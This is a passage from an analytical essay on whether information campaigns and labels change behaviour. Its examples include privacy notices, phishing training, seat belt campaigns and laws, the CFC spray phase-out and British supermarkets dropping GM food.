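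In other studies simpler notices did help, usually because people had a reason to read them. Researchers have tried "nutrition labels" for privacy, which show in a standard grid what data a company collects and who it shares the data with. Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022), in *User-friendly yet rarely read*, cite experiments in which such labels and short summaries helped people to find and understand information. But an earlier test of three formats on 749 internet users, *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, found that although standard formats made people faster, none of the three let them reliably understand companies' practices.

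Pearman and colleagues also ran an experiment, which found that simplifying a consent form helped people who read it carefully, but that most people did so only when asked. A large American health insurer was building a chatbot that would send customers' data to Google's servers, where US health privacy law would not apply. The researchers showed 761 people either the company's original consent form or one of two simpler versions, and asked what they had understood. They then showed people the form again and asked them to read it carefully. Understanding was poor with every version on the first reading, but people who had a simpler version understood it better on the second.

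The design of a notice also matters. In 2018 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British company that began as a government unit, ran six online experiments on contract terms and privacy policies for the UK government. Its 2019 guide for businesses recommends presenting key terms as questions and answers, adding icons, and giving information in short chunks when it matters. The guide rates the evidence as mixed for shortening the full terms and using simpler language, which are what most people mean by a simpler notice.

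A notice may affect people's understanding without affecting their choices. The legal scholar Joshua Mitts had people choose between two nearly identical companies, one of which displayed a pop-up warning about unwelcome terms in its contract. According to a summary by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, three warnings had virtually no effect on which company people chose, but six had some effect.

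Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz found a different obstacle when they asked 1,441 Americans to read extracts from Google's and Facebook's policies. Some read vague wording that the companies had since replaced, and others read a plain description of what the companies did. People seem to have read the extracts closely. They thought Google's scanning of their email was intrusive, but believed they had agreed to it whichever version they read. People who already assume that companies are entitled to do as they like will not learn much from clearer wording.

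App stores have since begun to require privacy labels, Apple's in December 2020 and Google's in 2022. The economists Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang compared iPhone apps with their Android versions, which had no labels at the time, and estimated that an app's weekly downloads fell by about 14% after its label appeared. That is a surprisingly large effect, given that many people never scroll down to see the label, and other changes Apple was making to its phones could have contributed to it. App makers fill in the labels themselves, and a *Washington Post* columnist who checked some in 2021 found that many were false.

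### Campaigns that tell people to be careful

Governments also run campaigns to make people safer online, with slogans such as "Stop. Think. Connect." In *What (if any) behaviour change techniques do government-led cybersecurity awareness campaigns use?*, van Steen, Norris and colleagues (2020) sorted the contents of the websites, videos and posters from 17 such campaigns by behaviour change technique.

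| What the campaign did | Campaigns out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Gave information or advice | 17 |
| Tried to persuade, for example with pictures of hackers | 9 |
| Gave step-by-step training | 6 |
| Offered a reward for safer behaviour | 0 |
| Made safer behaviour easier, beyond teaching it | 0 |

Only two of the 17 had published any measure of success, and those measures covered things like reach, website visitors and business partners. None had published a measure of whether people behaved more safely. Britain's Cyber Aware campaign reportedly cost £12 million, more than £6 for every visitor to its website.

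In *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns*, Bada, Sasse and Nurse (2019) try to explain why such campaigns fail. People often know the right answers to questions about security but don't act on them. The reasons are much the same as in Sasse's earlier work on employees and passwords: there is too much advice, it is complicated, and it gets in the way of what people are trying to do. The three researchers object that advice such as "use strong passwords" gives ordinary people a job that software companies should do. They advise against frightening people and recommend simple, consistent rules, along with practice and feedback.

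Most of this is sensible, but it reviews psychological theory and contains no measurements of campaigns failing. Almost nobody has measured the behaviour, so some of the campaigns may have worked. The advice about fear has some direct support. Van Steen and colleagues cite an experiment on more than 2,000 people in five European countries, in which messages about how to cope with a threat led to safer behaviour than messages about the threat itself.

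### Training people not to click

Employers can measure behaviour much better than governments can, because they own the computers their staff use. Many send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages that criminals use to steal passwords or plant harmful software. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake, and the explanation is unusually well timed because it appears within seconds.

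Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), tested phishing training in a trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. Four groups saw some form of training if they clicked, and the control group saw only an error message.

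On average, the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The table shows five of the ten emails, with an average for the four training groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Training groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
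| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

An average email sent to 1,000 employees would get about 138 clicks if they were untrained and about 120 if they had been through the training programme, and a criminal may need only one. How convincing the email was made far more difference than training, so employers should be wary of judging training without a control group. If a company sends the holiday email in January and the login email in June, clicks will fall sharply even if its staff have learned nothing, because the holiday email is more convincing.

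The main problem was that people didn't take the training. More than half of the sessions lasted ten seconds or less, and people finished only 24% of them. Employees who never clicked received no training, so the 1.7-point figure measures what an employer gains by running the programme, which is less than a person might gain by studying the material. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click in future than those who were given one and didn't finish. People who finish a lesson may be more careful anyway, although those who finished a plain page of text showed no such advantage.

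The hospital's compulsory annual course did no obvious good either. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the comparison would also show no difference if the course's benefit lasted for years. But earlier research found that scores on security quizzes returned to their old level within months, which gives little reason to expect such a lasting benefit.

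Other large trials have had similar results. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, people who received training after clicking did worse than people who received none, although warnings attached to suspicious emails helped. The same group's *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found a small benefit from training, but Ho and colleagues point out that an email warning of consequences for clicking again worked just as well. That suggests people benefited from the reminder rather than the lesson.

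In laboratory studies, by contrast, phishing training usually works. Volunteers in one study spent 15 minutes on the training. They and the students on the five-week GM food course spent far more time on the material than the hospital's employees did.

### Changing the setting instead

A small German study suggests that well-timed messages can help people browse more privately. In *The Effect of Nudges and Boosts on Browsing Privacy*, Ortloff, Zimmerman and colleagues (2021) tested a browser extension on 68 people for three weeks. During the second week, some people saw a daily score for how private their browsing had been. Others saw a daily fact, such as that an ad blocker cuts the number of outside companies on a page by 40%. Websites stored fewer new tracking files on the computers of people who saw scores, and people who saw facts had less contact with outside companies. Both improvements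 continued into the third week, though by then people were forgetting the facts.

Companies can go much further by changing the default. Two-step sign-in asks for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a tap on the owner's phone. Google had recommended it for years, but in 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than one in ten active accounts used it. In 2021 the company began switching it on for people who hadn't asked for it, and by early 2022 it had done so for more than 150 million accounts. Google reported that break-ins to those accounts had halved.

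That is Google's own figure, and the company didn't choose the accounts at random. But the change protected more people than any awareness campaign is known to have protected, without requiring them to understand anything. It also protects people who make mistakes, because a criminal who tricks someone into revealing their password still doesn't have their phone.

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Users could already limit this tracking in their settings, but most hadn't. When apps asked them directly, most refused. Estimates of how many refused vary widely because some firms count all users and others count only those who saw a prompt.

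The prompt tests what people want better than Google's change does, because users had to choose and either answer took one tap. It isn't neutral, though, because Apple wrote the question and the word "track" sounds sinister. Companies also made other changes after 2013 that required no action from users, such as encrypting more of the traffic to their websites.

### Why worried people do so little

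Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the "privacy paradox". There are four common explanations for it.

One explanation for the gap between concern and action is that people don't really care. This is true of many people, since 46% of Americans in the Pew survey were not very or not at all concerned about surveillance. Some of the others cared about it as a political question. While 52% were concerned about surveillance of Americans in general, only 38% were concerned about monitoring of their own email. A person can object to a government programme on principle without thinking that anybody is reading their messages, and encryption would not address that objection. So part of the gap comes from comparing a political opinion with a personal habit. But indifference can't easily explain why so many people refused tracking when Apple asked them.

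People may also not know what to do. In the Pew survey, 54% thought it would be difficult to find tools to protect their privacy, and nearly a third of those who had heard of the surveillance programmes didn't know about email encryption. Ignorance is probably an obstacle to using such tools, but it explains much less about the hospital employees, who had all had security training and could protect themselves by not clicking.

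Some people think protecting themselves is useless. The readers in Kugler and Strahilevitz's study believed they had already signed their rights away. One person told Pew they weren't expert enough to know whether a protection would work. Such pessimism is sometimes justified. For example, encrypted email works only if the recipient uses it too, so someone whose friends don't use it gains almost nothing by installing it.

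The best-supported explanation is that protection takes time and trouble, often because of how companies have designed their products. Behaviour changed most where companies removed the effort, and least where people had to find, install and keep using something. Haddon, Sasse and others who favour better design would have predicted this. But the evidence comes mainly from Google and Apple, and both cases could be explained in another way. People who keep a setting that Google chose for them may want it, or may not care enough to turn it off.

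An experiment could separate the four explanations, because each implies a different pattern of results. Researchers would randomly offer people who say they worry about their privacy some combination of clear instructions for a protective tool, proof that it works, and an automatic set-up that takes one tap. Six months later, they would check the software's records to see who was still using the tool.

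| Why people don't act | Do instructions help? | Does proof help? | Does one-tap set-up help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't care | No | No | Hardly |
| They don't know how | Yes | No | Yes |
| They think it is useless | No | Yes | No |
| It takes too much effort | No | No | Yes |

Many people will have more than one reason for not using a tool. Someone who thinks it is useless and also too much trouble would start using it only if it were both shown to work and easy to set up.

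Researchers would need three more groups to find out what people want from a default. One would start with the protection on, one would start with it off, and one would have to answer a neutrally worded question about whether to have it on. Suppose that 90% of the first group leave the protection on, 10% of the second turn it on, and 70% of the third choose it. About 60 people in every 100 would then want the protection but not turn it on themselves, and effort would explain most of the privacy paradox. If only 15% of the third group chose it, most of the people who kept it in the first group would be indifferent, and a company could switch it off without many of them objecting.

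## Seat belts and spray cans: what changed people's habits

Roadside counts of belt use make seat belt campaigns easier to judge than most. These campaigns also had advantages that privacy and antinuclear campaigns lacked. The belt was already in the car, fastening it took a few seconds, it protected the person wearing it, and most drivers believed that it worked. The campaigns still mostly failed, and belt use rose sharply only when governments made wearing one compulsory. By contrast, in the same decade, the amount of ozone-destroying gas released by American spray cans fell by about 41% before a federal ban took effect, even though no single shopper could noticeably affect the ozone layer.

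### One town, two television cables

Leon Robertson, William Haddon and their colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published the best test of a seat belt campaign in 1974. They ran it in a medium-sized town where advertisers tried out commercials. The town's cable television system had two separate cables, each serving about 6,500 households, so people a few doors apart could see different advertisements.

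The researchers began in other cities, where they watched traffic and then interviewed some of the drivers. Belt wearers were more likely than others to know someone who had been injured but not killed in a crash, so the six commercials focused on injuries. In one, a woman putting on make-up turned to show a scarred face. In another, a father lifted his son from a wheelchair into the car. One of the six won an advertising award.

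For nine months in 1971 and 1972, households on one cable received these commercials, often at peak times and about as frequently as a company would advertise a new product. The average viewer saw them two or three times a week. Households on the other cable saw none. Observers around the town recorded whether drivers were wearing belts and noted their number plates, so the researchers could trace each car to a household on one cable, the other or neither.

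Belt use was nearly the same in all three groups before, during and at the end of the campaign, and it never reached 20%. It fell slightly while the commercials were running, probably because belts were awkward to fasten over winter coats. Without the second cable for comparison, the researchers might have concluded that the commercials had discouraged people from wearing belts.

They could have missed a very small benefit. Bigelow (1979), in *Review of Programs Designed to Encourage Use of Safety Belts*, estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 fewer Americans would die each year if everybody wore a belt, at a time when only 14% of drivers did. Each extra percentage point of belt use would therefore save about 200 lives a year, or somewhat fewer if the most careful drivers responded first. A one-point rise would be hard to detect in one town, but it could easily have justified a national version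 of the campaign, which would have cost about $7 million.

### What drivers said and what they did

*An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety* (Fleischer, 1972) reported a similar result from California. In 1971, radio and television stations broadcast seat belt announcements heavily in one town and moderately often in a second, while a third town had no campaign. After 22,000 observations of vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews, Fleischer concluded that the announcements had little effect on belt use or attitudes to belts.

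The California stations had donated the airtime, so they may have aired the announcements when few people were watching. In 1977 American carmakers tried to do better by paying for airtime. After a campaign in Grand Rapids, Michigan, the share of drivers who told telephone interviewers that they wore belts always or most of the time rose from 29% to 41%. When Robertson checked traffic there in July, only 13% of drivers were wearing belts. In Milwaukee, which had no campaign, 48% claimed to wear belts regularly and 12% were wearing them.

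The carmakers then advertised across south-east Michigan and found that belt use on the road rose from 14.7% to 21%. A government contractor who counted in three Michigan cities found no rise. The carmakers had an interest in the result, because they faced a rule requiring them to fit airbags or automatic belts. But Bigelow notes that their survey covered far more places than the rival surveys, so the campaign may have had a small effect.

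The psychologists in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, thought the advertisements had the wrong content. Only about one car trip in 3.5 million ends in a fatal accident, and about one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Drivers who leave the belt off nearly always arrive safely and save a little effort, so each trip rewards the bad habit. A lurid picture of a crash does not alter this if they are sure they won't have one. Slovic and his colleagues suggested telling people about the risk over 50 years of driving, at 800 trips a year:

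chance of at least one disabling injury = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 33%

The same calculation gives about a 1% chance of dying. In a small experiment, mostly on students, 39% of people who read these lifetime figures expected to wear belts more often. Only 4 of the 41 who read the figures for a single trip expected to change at all. Each group also read a short argument for or against belts that matched its figures, so the figures may not explain the whole difference.

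Waller, Li and colleagues (1983) put messages from this line of work to a harder test in *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages*. They invited people in North Carolina to three sessions and divided them into six groups. Four received seat-belt messages, for example about the one-in-three chance of injury or the physics of a crash, and two received a message about exercise. Between the second and third sessions, participants telephoned 15 times to hear their message again. Observers noted whether participants wore seat belts as they drove in and out.

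The messages had no observable effect on belt use, but people who received them became more likely to name accidents as a major health problem, so they had taken in some of the content. The researchers aimed for only about 40 people per group, so they could have missed a modest improvement, but they would probably have noticed a change as large as the one the students had predicted for themselves.

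### Britain before and after the law

British drivers heard the slogan "Clunk click every trip" for much of the 1970s, a reference to the sounds of shutting the car door and fastening the seat belt. Some of the advertisements showed the terrible results of not wearing a belt, according to *Test your knowledge*, a motoring website's history of the subject. Yet Mackay, in *Seat Belt Use Under Voluntary and Mandatory Conditions*, found that belt use stayed at around 30% throughout the decade. It might have fallen without the slogan, but there is no sign of a lasting rise.

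Seat belts became compulsory for drivers and front-seat passengers on 31 January 1983. Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, gives the government's estimates, which were based on observations at 55 sites.

| 1983 | Drivers wearing a belt | Front-seat passengers wearing a belt |
|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 51% |
| February | 93% | 92% |
| March | 95% | 95% |

Belt use in January was already well above its 1970s level. Blakemore's *Trial Goes Full Circle* reports that the Department of Transport had just spent £680,000 on publicity for the law. Some people probably started wearing belts early because they knew the law was coming. The comparison with the 1970s is rough, because the two sets of counts may have covered different roads, and belt use before the law ranged from 25–30% on minor roads in towns to about 50% on motorways.

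Very few people were punished, with Blakemore reporting 7,262 prosecutions in the law's first 11 months. Britain had roughly 16 million cars, so if one driver in 20 was unbelted, there was about one prosecution for every hundred unbelted drivers. The habit still lasted, and forty years later ETA's *2 million UK drivers refuse to wear seat belt* (2023) put belt use among drivers at 94.8%.

A seat belt law can also fail, as Puerto Rico's did. Belt use was very high just after the law came in. Then legislators replaced the first two fines with warnings, the police lost interest, and by late 1974 use had dropped to about 7%. A publicity campaign combined with police warnings raised it to about 25% in 1975, and the return of fines with moderate enforcement raised it to 33%. When enforcement lapsed again, use fell back to about 7%, despite further campaigns in 1976 and 1978. Changes in enforcement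 would explain both declines and the recovery between them. British drivers may have been more willing to obey than Puerto Rican drivers, or may have overestimated how closely the police were watching.

Some critics accepted that the British law had got more people to wear seat belts but doubted that it had made anyone safer. John Adams of University College London argued that road safety campaigns had mainly moved the danger from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists. The statisticians James Durbin and Andrew Harvey estimated that deaths and serious injuries among car drivers fell by 23%. They also found a 5% rise among cyclists and a slight fall among pedestrians, both small enough to be due to chance.

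### Spray cans and the ozone shield

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the propellant gases in many spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. An article in Resources, written after the American ban, cites a National Academy of Sciences estimate that continued emissions would eventually thin the layer by 11 to 16% and might make skin cancer about 50% more common.

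People could easily understand a much shorter version, in which spray cans were damaging a shield that protects them from the sun. American regulators also used the term "ozone shield". Campaigners who wanted to "ban the can" could make their case without mentioning chlorine.

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's announcement *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), aerosols released 511 million pounds of these gases in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977. The first stage of the ban, which stopped companies from making CFCs for most aerosols, took effect in October 1978. The ban itself therefore can't have caused the fall, although the expectation of a ban might have.

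Nor does the fall show how many people changed their habits, because the total depends on three things:

gas released = cans sold × share of cans containing CFCs × CFCs per can

The whole fall in CFC use in sprays could have come from shoppers giving up two in every five CFC sprays, or from manufacturers changing the gas in the same share of cans while customers kept buying the same brands. The EPA thought people might not notice any difference after the ban, because many producers had already switched to other gases or to pumps.

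One of those producers was SC Johnson, an American household-products company. The company's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* recounts how its chief executive, Sam Johnson, announced on 17 June 1975 that it had stopped using CFCs. It took out full-page newspaper advertisements and planned a label that began "Use with confidence". Customers who kept buying the same product no longer released CFCs when they used it, whether or not they had heard of ozone.

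This account comes from the company, which stresses Johnson's principles but also says that the replacement gases, propane and isobutane, were among the cheapest available and saved it millions of dollars. In 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reported that products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. Price can explain why switching was easy, but not its timing, because these gases were already cheap before 1974.

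The expectation of regulation explains the timing better. Oregon passed a ban in 1975. The National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger in September 1976, federal agencies then announced that they would phase out the gases, and in May 1977 they published a timetable. Manufacturers who expected regulation had good reason to switch early. Official warning labels explain much less of the fall. The agencies hoped that labels would persuade shoppers to cut back, but the main requirement applied only to products shipped after October 1977, by which time most of the fall must already have happened.

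Shoppers probably played some part. A company has little reason to print "contains no fluorocarbons" on a can unless it thinks customers care. By 1977, only a third to a half of the 2.4 billion aerosols sold each year in the United States used CFCs, so customers who did care could pick up a different spray, a pump or a roll-on from the same shelf. The two annual totals can't show how many people switched, but yearly sales of each type of product would.

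Refrigerators and air conditioners contained the same ozone-depleting gases as spray cans, and the CPSC attributed about 40% of American CFC emissions to uses other than aerosols. But shoppers had no cheap CFC-free refrigerator to buy instead, and hardly anyone gave theirs up. The image of a threatened ozone shield was therefore not enough on its own to change what people did.

### What moves habits in general

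Rice and Atkin cite pooled figures on 48 American health campaigns from Snyder and Hamilton's *U.S. health campaign effectiveness* (2000), including a 17% effect where enforcement accompanied the message. *Policy Interventions to Tackle the Obesogenic Environment* puts the effect at only about 5% for campaigns that relied on persuasion alone.

An effect of 5 percentage points is easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in belt use from 15% to 20%, researchers would need to observe about 900 drivers in each group. That is far more than Waller and her colleagues had, though it is feasible in a roadside survey. Snyder and Hamilton think many evaluations miss real effects because they are small.

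When Snyder and other colleagues later compared campaigns by topic, seat belt campaigns had the largest average effect, with a correlation of .15, against .05 for smoking and .04 for cancer screening. Many later belt campaigns told drivers about a law, which may explain why this result differs from that of the cable experiment. The slogan "Click It or Ticket", for example, accompanies two weeks of conspicuous policing. *Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes in Upstate and Long Island New York* cites findings that observed belt use rose in at least 43 of the 50 states and territories that took part.

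Supporters of advertising sometimes credit it with what laws did. AEF's *Seat Belt Education (1985-Present)*, an advertising foundation's history of a campaign featuring two crash-test dummies, says that American belt use rose from 11% to 47% between 1982 and 1988. But New York passed the first state belt law in 1984, and more than half of the states had one by 1988. *A meta-analytic review of mass media campaigns*, a doctoral dissertation, is also more positive than Robertson, concluding that belt and child-seat campaigns have generally worked. It covers campaigns with police enforcement or rewards as well as those with only a message, so its overall conclusion is weak evidence about the effect of messages alone.

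*A Review of Determinants of Behavior and their Efficacy* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) covers much more than campaigns. It draws on 145 papers that pooled studies of health, the environment, work and other subjects, and averages the effects of each approach. It reports odds ratios, which show how much an approach multiplies the odds that a person will do something. The table converts some of these ratios into the number of people in 100 who would do something if 20 would do it anyway.

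| What the programme tried to change | Odds ratio | People in 100 who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.16 | 22 |
| Legal and administrative penalties | 1.24 | 24 |
| Emotions, including fear | 1.49 | 27 |
| Reminders and tracking | 1.91 | 32 |
| Trustworthiness of institutions | 2.12 | 35 |
| Beliefs about what other people do | 2.20 | 35 |
| Practical skills | 2.36 | 37 |
| Habits | 2.67 | 40 |

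Among the social and structural approaches, those that gave people better access to a behaviour, for instance by providing something they needed for it, worked best of all. Programmes that taught people about a subject worked worst. They changed behaviour little, even though people who know more about a subject tend to behave differently, with an average odds ratio of 2.12.

The low score for penalties is hard to reconcile with Britain's experience, where seat belt use rose from 50% to 93% in a month, multiplying the odds of wearing a belt by about 13. Albarracín and colleagues conclude that legal sanctions do not appear to guide behaviour, but their average combines cases too different for it to predict any one of them well. It includes attempts to deter crime, which differ from belt laws in important ways. Obeying a belt law takes seconds and costs nothing, most drivers already thought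 belts were a good idea, and a police officer can see at a glance who is disobeying.

### When a simple message is enough

Neither simplicity nor self-interest explains why people changed their use of spray cans but not of seat belts. "Buckle up" is a very simple message, and a belt protects the person who wears it. The benefit of giving up a CFC spray was spread over the whole world, and ozone loss, like nuclear war, was a danger nobody could reduce alone. On both grounds, the belt campaigns should have done better.

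Switching aerosols took much less effort than wearing a seat belt, though. Drivers had to fasten the belt on every trip, whereas sales of 2.4 billion aerosols a year came to only about 11 per person, of which around four or five contained CFCs. Choosing an alternative took no longer, usually cost less, and gave the same results, so even a slight worry about ozone could change what people bought. Manufacturers could also make the change for customers who had paid no attention to the warnings, as Google later did with its sign-in settings.

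The two cases suggest that a simple message can change a habit if people can act on it during a choice they are already making, and if the new option is about as cheap, easy and satisfying as the old one. The change will go further if a few companies can make it for everyone. If the new habit takes repeated effort, the message will probably also need a rule that people expect to be enforced. These conditions come from looking back at two cases, so they need testing on others.

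Australia seems to be an exception. Belts were already compulsory there, but many people wore them too loose, with the webbing twisted or the buckle over the stomach, and this caused injuries. Johnston and Cameron (1979), in *The Use of Television Publicity to Modify Seat Belt Wearing Behaviour*, used roadside surveys to test a television campaign about the problem. Short, intense exposure significantly reduced all three faults. American seat belt advertising had failed, but the Australian campaign asked for much less. The law already made people put the belt on, and straightening it took only another second. A regular driver might also have needed to adjust it only once. The result therefore fits the conditions fairly well, although the campaign would have been harder without the law.

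In *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022) recruited 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt and sent some of them text messages for six weeks. At the end, 41% of those who got the messages said that they always wore one, compared with 20% of the control group. The messages added no penalty and did not make belts any easier to use. If the effect is real, regular prompts can do what television commercials could not, which would fit the findings of Albarracín and her colleagues, who rated reminders as fairly effective. But the participants reported their own belt use, and in Grand Rapids drivers reported about three times as much belt use as observers saw. Researchers could repeat the trial using the sensors that cars now have to detect whether the driver has buckled up.

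## Campaigns that changed what companies and governments did

When American spray-can makers gave up CFCs, they changed the habits of customers who had never thought about ozone. On the pressure view, campaigns often succeed this way, by getting a company or government to change while most people carry on as before. This is hard to test because each decision happens only once and has no control group. The best available method is to trace the steps from message to decision, check that they happened in the right order, and consider what else could have caused the decision.

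### Tomato paste and "Frankenstein food"

In 1992 Paul Lewis, a professor of English in Boston, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a letter to the *New York Times*. British newspapers later preferred "Frankenstein food". Both terms imply that scientists have made something unnatural and dangerous, without explaining what they did to the plant or how it could hurt anyone.

British shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. In February 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling paste made from GM tomatoes, which Zeneca had developed and grew in California. The cans were prominently labelled, and the shelves had leaflets about the technology. By July 1998 the two chains had sold 1.6 million cans, according to Goddard's *A puree genius at his work* (1998). The GM paste outsold the ordinary kind in some stores, especially in university towns, and The Independent's *Experts approve genetically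 altered tomatoes* put its share at half the market.

A 170-gram can of GM tomato paste cost 29p, the same as 142 grams of ordinary paste, so it was about a sixth cheaper by weight. The Independent's *Canned tomatoes get gene treatment* attributed its strong sales to the price. Don Grierson, the Nottingham biologist behind the tomato, credited the label, which let people choose. Every can was both cheap and labelled, so the sales figures can't show how much each mattered.

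*The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* (2000) reports that sales then fell dramatically in the autumn of 1998, and links the fall to Árpád Pusztai's television appearance that August and the publicity that followed. It puts total sales at just over 1.8 million cans by early 1999, which implies about 55,000 cans a month up to July 1998 and roughly 30,000 a month afterwards. Some of the fall may have been a supply problem, because Zeneca was already short of tomatoes in July. But if shoppers turned against the paste, they did so several months before the supermarkets withdrew it. That would count against the strict form of the pressure view, in which customers' habits hardly matter.

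### How the supermarkets gave way

The supermarkets' decisions came in a rush, apart from the first.

| Date | Company that said it would drop GM ingredients |
|---|---|
| April 1998 | Iceland, a frozen-food chain |
| 16 March 1999 | Marks & Spencer |
| 17 March 1999 | Sainsbury's |
| By 29 March 1999 | Waitrose |
| 27 April 1999 | Tesco and Unilever |
| By 30 April 1999 | Nestlé and Cadbury |

Iceland wanted to be known as the only big food retailer to offer customers a choice. It was not responding to a boycott, because the labelled paste was still selling well in other shops when Iceland acted.

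The later decisions followed a burst of newspaper coverage. *The ‘Great GM Food Debate’* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study of that coverage for a House of Lords committee, describes how an environmental group organised a letter from scientists in support of Pusztai, which the *Guardian* published on 12 February 1999. GM food was then the main national news story for eight to ten days. The *Daily Mail* and the *Express*, which were competing for readers, had already been campaigning against it. Political reporters wrote roughly a third of the news articles whose authors could be classified, and science and technology reporters wrote roughly a tenth. *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce* (Houchin, 1999) reports that supermarkets' customer-care lines jammed and many chains set up special hotlines.

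This sequence of events is fairly well documented. The publicity came first, then the telephone calls, and the biggest withdrawals followed within about ten weeks. The companies said they were responding to public concern, but they didn't claim that most of their customers wanted a ban. FWi's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* (1999) reports that one in four customers in Tesco's survey wanted GM products removed, while its technical director said the great majority wanted choice. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change. The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*, a strongly pro-GM article, reports that when asked how many, the company gave "rather a small percentage". Even fewer customers actively wanted GM food.

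Tesco risked losing more sales by keeping modified ingredients than by removing them, which helps to explain why a minority of customers was enough to change its policy. Waugh (1999), in *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned*, gives Tesco's turnover as £18.5 billion and says that just over 150 of its 20,000 own-label products contained modified soya or maize. If 1% of its trade had gone to other shops, Tesco would have lost £185 million of sales a year. Hardly anyone would have left because Tesco changed the soya in its ready meals. The other big chains had already withdrawn modified ingredients, so angry customers could easily shop elsewhere, and each withdrawal made it riskier for the remaining chains to hold out.

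Greenpeace's director at the time, Peter Melchett, later told Reuters Events that "the battleground was really with the retailers". Monsanto would have been harder to hurt, because its customers were farmers, most of them in America.

Durant and Lindsey think the February letter triggered the controversy over GM food but was not its underlying cause, and that another event might have triggered it just as well. In their account, public opinion had been turning since 1996 because of the BSE crisis and the arrival of unlabelled GM soya. A quarter of the articles on GM food in January 1999 mentioned BSE. Melchett disagrees about BSE, pointing out that GM food also met opposition in Japan, where BSE had not been an issue.

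*Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) shows that the movement against genetic engineering began in the United States, decades before the British food scares. Yet the British movement effectively closed its country's market to GM food, while the American one had a negligible impact, according to Schurman and Munro's *Targeting capital*. Schurman and Munro look for the reason in the structure of the food industry. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many under their own brands, so campaigners had to pressure only a handful of companies, and those companies could give orders to their suppliers. This plausibly explains the speed of the British withdrawals. But the two countries also differed in their food scares, newspapers and trust in regulators, and a comparison of two countries can't rule out those explanations.

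### The European halt on approvals

The link between the campaign and European law is weaker. The European Union approved no new GM crops or foods containing live GM organisms between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Seven other governments promised to be more cautious. Britain joined neither group, although its newspapers had run the fiercest campaign.

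"Frankenstein food" headlines can't have been the main cause of the halt to GM approvals in Europe. The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* describes British unease as infectious, but also reports that Austria and Luxembourg had their own bans, that France had put a GM maize on hold, and that Greens had just entered government in Germany. Each country had its own campaigners, farmers and coalition politics. A few governments were enough to block an approval, so opponents did not need to win over most governments or most Europeans.

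European officials denied that there was a general halt to GM approvals. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that a general halt had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused unjustified delay. By then the European Union had adopted the stricter rules and resumed approvals, mostly for imports. European farmers still grew very little GM maize and almost no other GM crops.

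In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the existing GMO law also covered plants made by gene editing, a newer technology that can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from an unrelated species. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and the Parliament and member governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. The new rules came into force on 16 July 2026, but the old ones still apply until 17 July 2028.

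The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that the new regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have come from ordinary breeding, and they are exempt from most GMO rules. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and member states may ban farmers from growing them. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

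Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, calls this the deregulation of most new GMOs in the face of fierce opposition. But the old campaign influenced the text. A plant that tolerates weedkiller or makes a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the change to its DNA, and most GM crops of the 1990s had those traits. Seed and other planting material for category 1 plants must be labelled, but the food need not be. Shoppers will therefore not have the kind of choice that British shoppers had with the tomato paste, and sales will be poor evidence of whether they accept the technology.

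### What labels did in Vermont

American campaigners for labels on GM food mostly lost when they put the question to voters. Ballot proposals failed in California in 2012, Washington in 2013, and Colorado and Oregon in 2014. But Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014, which took effect on 1 July 2016. Companies such as General Mills and Campbell's decided that separate packaging for a state with about 0.2% of the country's people would be too much trouble, and announced labels for the whole country. Within a month of the law taking effect, Congress overrode it with a national standard that gave companies more ways to disclose GM ingredients.

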